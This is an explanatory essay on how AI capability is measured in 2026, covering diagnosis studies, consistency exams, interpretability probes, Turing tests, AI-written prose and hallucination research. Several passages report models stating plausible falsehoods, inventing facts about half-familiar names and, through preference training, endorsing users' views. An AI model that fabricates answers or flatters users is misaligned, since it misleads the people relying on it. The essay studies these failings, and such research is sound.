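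Much of this ability comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the difficult cases, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Adding the debating roles raised the score by about four points and cut the cost of tests by roughly $3,000 a case. The roles improved the score of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, far more, from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

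The difficult cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so a model could have been trained on some of them. That is less likely for the emergency records, which come from a hospital database that researchers have to apply to use, and the system still led by more than 33 points on those records. The comparison also favoured the system because hospitals usually refer cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or a team, and the study tested neither.

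Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that the researchers selected emergency patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and left out those who went straight to intensive care. When a file had no answer to a question, the software that stood in for the patient's record could make one up. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the official diagnosis in 13, so some of the other official diagnoses are probably wrong too.

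This is much better evidence of medical ability than a licensing exam, because choosing which questions to ask is a large part of diagnosis. The study did not test whether patients would get better if their doctor used the system. Microsoft plans a trial at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system.

### Right every time

An exam candidate answers each question once. At work, the same sort of task comes up again and again, and a clerk who gets 97 invoices right in 100 may cause more trouble than the figure suggests. Small error rates mount up over a series, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the figures are:

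| Answers in the series | Calculation | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.97⁵ | 86% |
| 16 | 0.97¹⁶ | 61% |

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this kind of consistency on easy questions. In one question, the model sees a picture of several coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

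The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the strict score, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score at 92.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

If errors were independent, models with 97% accuracy would have passed about 61% of the families. They passed about 86% because their errors were concentrated in a few families. At 97% accuracy, a set of 16 answers contains about half an error on average, so the 14% or so of families with any errors must have averaged three or four each. The leading models were therefore reliable on most kinds of question and less reliable on a few. This is easier to manage than random failure, provided the user knows which kinds cause trouble.

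The models also scored lower on these questions than they would on a random selection of easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once. Four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, so people would also lose marks under the strict rule.

This is roughly the exam Davis wanted, made of things too obvious to ask a student. In text, the best models now know most of what "any fool knows", and he was wrong to expect that school science would almost certainly need major advances in how programs represent knowledge. The models do worse with pictures. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Extra reasoning time helped with text but did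 much less for these errors. Su and colleagues found the same weakness in their visual test, where more than half of the counting questions in an early round were left unsolved by every model.

People have weaknesses of their own, however. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgement, including how a scene changes when something moves. On real scenes, GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of questions about relative position correctly and people 87.2%. On questions about whether an object lay within a certain distance, or how many did, the scores were 85.6% and 71.3%. These margins are rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. On simulated scenes, people were still ahead of the untrained models. People's errors on real scenes came mostly from failing to update the scene after the movement. On questions about which object was now in front, every wrong answer they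 gave had been right before anything moved.

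## What fluent writing shows

Gates wanted machines to write fluently as well as pass tests, and writing is harder to grade. A grammatical page can still wander, and a coherent one can be false, or true but dull. Language models learned to write grammatically first, and to stay coherent over several pages some years later. Their accuracy has improved but is uneven, and whether their prose is worth reading depends a good deal on the reader.

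### Grammar without knowledge

The sentence generators that Gates wrote as a beginner needed only a pattern and some word lists. With 100 nouns, 50 verbs and 100 objects, such a program can produce 500,000 different sentences, all of them grammatical because the programmer wrote the grammar into the pattern.

A bigram model learns a little grammar on its own. It counts how often each word follows another in a text, then chooses each new word based only on the one before it. Suppose its whole training text is "The dog chased the cat. The cat ate the fish. The fish ate the worm."

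| After this word | The next word is |
|---|---|
| the | cat (2 times in 6), fish (2 in 6), dog (1 in 6), worm (1 in 6) |
| dog | chased (always) |
| chased, ate | the (always) |
| cat, fish | ate (half the time), end of sentence (half the time) |
| worm | end of sentence (always) |

Starting from "the", the model can now write a sentence it has never seen:

p("the fish ate the cat") = 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/36

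"The cat ate the fish", which is in the training text, also has a probability of 1/36. The counts don't record which animal eats which. Even the grammar holds only from one word to the next. The model can write "The cat ate the fish ate the worm", with a probability of 1/216, because it has no record at the second "ate" that the sentence already has a verb.

Language models predict better when they use more of the preceding words, but any short, fixed limit will fail on some sentences. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example for trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. Two sentences begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The previous two words are "out of" in both, so the model cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two openings are equally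 common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

Attention removed this limit by giving the model access to all the earlier text. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google began offering to selected users in September 2026, accepts a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That is enough for several novels. Access alone does not make a story consistent, so a program that writes ten consistent pages must also have some way of keeping track of who did what. Coherence is therefore much better evidence than grammar that a model has learned something about its subject.

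### An octopus on the telegraph line

Some linguists deny that it is evidence of understanding at all. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case in 2020. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of a sentence is a link between its form (the marks or sounds) and something outside language, which is what the speaker wants to communicate about the world.
2. A language model's training data contains only form.
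3. Nobody can work out the link from form alone.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data.

Bender and Koller support the claim about form alone with a story. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one person will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place.

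The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for an opinion, the octopus can reply that it is a cool idea, because it has seen similar replies follow similar messages. It could not build the catapult, because it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to use some sticks as a weapon, the octopus has no useful advice to give.

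In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the idea its famous name, the "stochastic parrot". Stochastic means governed by chance. They wrote that a language model stitches together forms from its training data according to their probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". Their paper was mainly about the costs and biases of large models, but it also argued that people cannot help looking for a mind behind a text, so the coherence they find in a model's writing is partly their own work.

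ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, is early evidence for that claim. It followed simple rules, such as turning "I am unhappy" into a question about being unhappy, yet some users confided in it.

### What prediction may require

The premise that training data contains only form no longer holds for many models. They learn from pictures as well as text, and reinforcement learning rewards them when their programs run correctly. Bender and Koller had accepted that a system could learn something about meaning from data that connects form to the world, such as programs together with tests of what the programs should do. Their conclusion was about text alone, so it does not automatically apply to the models of 2026.

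The bear example has also been a poor forecast. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the islander's plea for help and printed its replies, which were useless, but a current chatbot gives sensible advice. They could fairly answer that the internet is full of advice about bears, whereas the islanders had never discussed one. But in that case the story is little evidence about a machine trained on almost everything people have written about almost every danger.

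The more interesting reply is that even when a model has only text to learn from, the form of that text can reveal something about the world, because the world leaves patterns in what people write about it. Travellers mention Lyon and Marseille together more often than Lyon and Osaka, so a network that has to predict travel writing could do so more efficiently if it arranged the cities roughly as on a map. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could estimate the latitudes and longitudes of places from the numbers inside Llama 2, a model that had learned only from text.

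Kenneth Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2022 with the board game Othello. Each move must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a player has to know the colour of discs all over the board to know which moves are legal. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million lists of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3". They did not give it the rules, a picture of the board or any indication that there was a board. It learned to continue games with legal moves about 99.99% of the time.

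To find out how, they trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the numbers inside the transformer. The probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong. A probe trained on a transformer with random weights got about 26% wrong, so most of the information came from what the transformer had learned.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether the network used its internal board. They altered the internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using its internal board to predict moves.

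Such internal models can be patchy. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It nearly always gave a valid route, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets and forced detours, its accuracy fell to about two-thirds. A network that predicts well may have learned a rough model plus many local rules, and its flaws become visible only when something unusual happens.

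In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-sized language model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and examined its internal activity as it wrote a rhyming second line. Patterns standing for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of the line, though the researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. The line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, it wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that did not rhyme. So a model that writes one token at a time can still choose a word several tokens ahead and build the line towards it. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, so nobody knows how typical this is.

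A defender of the octopus argument can say that an Othello board is still only a pattern in the moves, and that none of this links the word "rabbit" to rabbits. If meaning requires that link by definition, no discovery inside a text-only model could supply it, and the argument becomes partly a dispute about the word "meaning". But calling a model a parrot also implies that it works by merely stringing together forms that have appeared together before, and the experiments are strong evidence against that.

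### Passing for a person

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person by written conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California San Diego carried out the test as Turing described it, with each judge talking to a person and a machine at the same time. They released their results in 2025, and a later version with an added experiment appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

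In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Dolan (2026) reports a test with 126 students from the university and 158 people recruited online. Judges saw a split screen and knew that one side was a machine and the other a person. After five minutes, they had to say which was the person. An added experiment gave 205 new participants fifteen minutes. If judges couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the machine as the person half the time.

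| System | Judged human (%), 5 minutes, with persona | 5 minutes, no persona | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73 | 36 | – |
| GPT-5, with persona | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56 | 38 | 56 (with persona) |
| GPT-4o | – | 21 | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23 | 17 |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. When GPT-4.5 used it, judges picked the model over the real person almost three times out of four. The longer conversations do not seem to have helped the judges much, since LLaMa's score stayed the same. GPT-5's lower score may be due to the model as much as to the extra time.

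Of the judges who met ELIZA, a rule-following program from the 1960s, 23% chose it over a human being as the real person, so some of them were guessing or asking questions that revealed little. Most judges made small talk about people's days, opinions and feelings. They took typing errors, gaps in knowledge and informal replies as signs of a person. The students did slightly better than the online group, possibly because they could ask about life on their own campus.

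Without the persona, GPT-4.5 lost to the real person nearly two times in three. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen takes this to mean that the models can appear human but may be less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like", which the researchers did for them by writing the persona. That is a fair reading, but preference training may also explain the result. It produces a polite, well-informed assistant, which is what the judges were suspicious of, and a model told only that it is in a Turing test may keep behaving that way.

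The persona also made the model seem less knowledgeable. Turing had imagined the machine showing its intelligence, but GPT-4.5 won by sounding casual and fallible. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems.

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, a lower standard than a tie. Judges who met GPT-4.5 without its persona were right 64% of the time, which meets that standard. The result is very strong evidence that machines can hold a convincing short conversation. It is much weaker evidence about longer relationships, or about judges who know where current models tend to fail.

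### Prose that readers choose

Gates used ChatGPT for fun as well as work. He told Konrad that he had recited a poem it wrote and had to admit he could not have written it himself. In a study that Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published in late 2024, non-expert readers tried to tell poems by famous poets from imitations by GPT-3.5. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Other readers rated the imitations higher on most qualities. Porter and Machery suggested that the imitations were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for incoherence.

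In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked writers trained in university creative writing programmes to imitate 50 prize-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same from instructions and examples. Then 28 expert readers and 131 ordinary readers compared passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. The experts strongly preferred the human passages, both as imitations and for the quality of the writing, while the ordinary readers were divided.

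The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors. The experts now preferred the machine's passages, by a wide margin as imitations and by a smaller one as writing. Ordinary readers' preferences shifted in the same direction. Detection software, which had flagged 97% of the earlier machine passages, flagged 3% of the new ones. Much of the change came from removing habits such as piling up clichés. The median cost was $81 per author.

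So the flat style of an ordinary chatbot is a poor guide to what the underlying network can do. As with the persona in the Turing test, the model did better once people had decided what it should sound like. But a passage of 450 words tests only sentences and paragraphs, not plot, the development of an argument or the choice of a subject that deserves a book. The machine also had an admired author's life's work to copy from. The study is good evidence that a machine can write a page experts enjoy, but it isn't evidence about novels.

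### The same page again

A page can also be good on its own but tiresome to someone who has read many like it. In a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some using story ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative, but those stories were also more like one another.

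Switching to another company's model adds less variety than one might expect. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver.

Preference training probably causes part of this. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people who rank answers tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, even among answers of equal quality. Training on such rankings has roughly this effect:

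new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ is greater than 1

The more strongly raters prefer familiar text, the larger γ becomes. Suppose a pretrained model would call time a river 50% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 20%. If γ is 3, cubing these probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum gives 78%, 17% and 5%, so the raters' slight bias has made the most common answer dominate.

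The network can still produce the less common answers, though. Zhang and colleagues asked models to write five answers and state the probability of each, which made the models' creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

A more recent analysis tested how long such habits last by taking 50 quirks of language models that papers had described between late 2022 and late 2025 and repeating the original requests with 20 models released up to late 2026. According to UA.News' *Новые ИИ-модели почти перестали выдумывать академические ссылки*, nearly half of the quirks had mostly gone, on average about 16 months after they were described. One quirk, describing dark-skinned women as resilient far too often, lasted more than three years. Models had become worse at producing random numbers and favoured their own writing over others' more than before. A language model used to judge prose may therefore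 praise AI writing partly because it is familiar.

### Why a fluent model states falsehoods

Gates told Konrad that OpenAI's early models had to be trained to do Sudoku, and that after a mistake one would output the explanation that it had mistyped. The explanation was false, because the model did not type, but it was a good prediction of what people write after a mistake.

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

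They trace such errors first to pretraining. A model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can't work out one that was missing from its training text. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher lists 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird will be of an unlisted species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

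They also prove a more general result, by comparing writing with judging. Imagine that a model has to sort statements into true and false, and that half of them are true. Leaving out some small corrections:

share of false statements it writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges

A model that misjudges 10% of such statements would therefore write falsehoods at least 20% of the time. A model could avoid this by answering "I don't know" to everything, but pretraining rewards it for matching its training text, which includes, for example, obituaries that give dates. The result holds even if every sentence in that text is true.

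Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that exams discourage this, because most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. For a model that is 40% sure of its best guess, the choice looks like this:

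| Threshold | Penalty for a mistake | Expected score of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary exam) | 0 | 0.4 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | 0.4 − 0.6 × 9 = −5.0 | "I don't know" |

Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine was Humanity's Last Exam.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows that accuracy scores can hide how often a model makes false statements. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many false statements.

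*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two more explanations for hallucination, which it treats as complementary to Kalai's. One is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right about every possible input, which would mean that developers can manage hallucination but never eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues respond that a program with a small database and a calculator could answer what it knows and decline everything else. The two claims can both be right, since a model that declines a question has not answered it correctly. The other explanation is that preference training rewards agreement, because people tend to like answers that match their views. The 2026 analysis of quirks supports this as a separate cause, since it found that models had become more inclined to endorse their users' preferences even as they nearly stopped inventing academic references.

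In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a pattern inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that made it decline questions by default. Signs that the model recognised a name switched this pattern off. When the name was familiar but the model knew little else about the person, it stopped declining and made something up. This fits Kalai's theory, since the model was able to hold back but didn't always do so when it should have.

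### How often models are wrong in late 2026

Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets 0. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0 in November 2025, when the test was new. A revised version in October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon leads the revised test with 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the rise, because scores across 86 models were almost identical on the published questions and on those the company keeps private.

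The test's "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. A September 2026 comparison on the older version of the test is an example. The figures for wrong and other answers are calculated from the published ones.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
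| Right answers (% of all questions) | 50 | 63 |
| Hallucination rate (%) | 15 | 51 |
| Wrong answers (% of all questions) | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Partial answers and refusals (% of all questions) | 42.5 | 18.1 |
| Overall score | 42 | 43 |

The overall scores are nearly equal, but the models would be useful to different people. Someone preparing a court filing should prefer Argon, which made fewer than half as many false statements. Someone looking for leads to check would get more from Astra. The difference also suggests that developers can choose how readily a model guesses.

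OpenAI's own figure for Astra looks far better than 51%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that Astra's launch page first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate. Two rates for one model can both be accurate if they come from questions of different difficulty and are divided by different totals, so a hallucination rate means little without its definition.

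Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of court cases worldwide involving AI-generated errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. This may be because models improved or because lawyers started checking for errors. In academic papers, the number of invented references has grown since 2023, even though new models rarely produce them. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told *Nature* that the likely reason is wider use of language models, including older ones.

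The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 everyday questions to leading chatbots daily for ten weeks in 2026, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found many reliable answers, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims circulating about the sensitive topics. But several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

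Other mistakes came from facts that had changed. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists some of them. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 a week as the allowance for asylum seekers after it had risen to £9.95. To avoid such mistakes, a model has to look up the current facts. Better calibration would not fully prevent them, because the training data can strongly support an answer that was true when training ended but no longer is.

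Looking things up can introduce new errors. On 4 August, when Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and answered 12,210. The arithmetic was correct, but the answer included arrivals on 1 August. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet.
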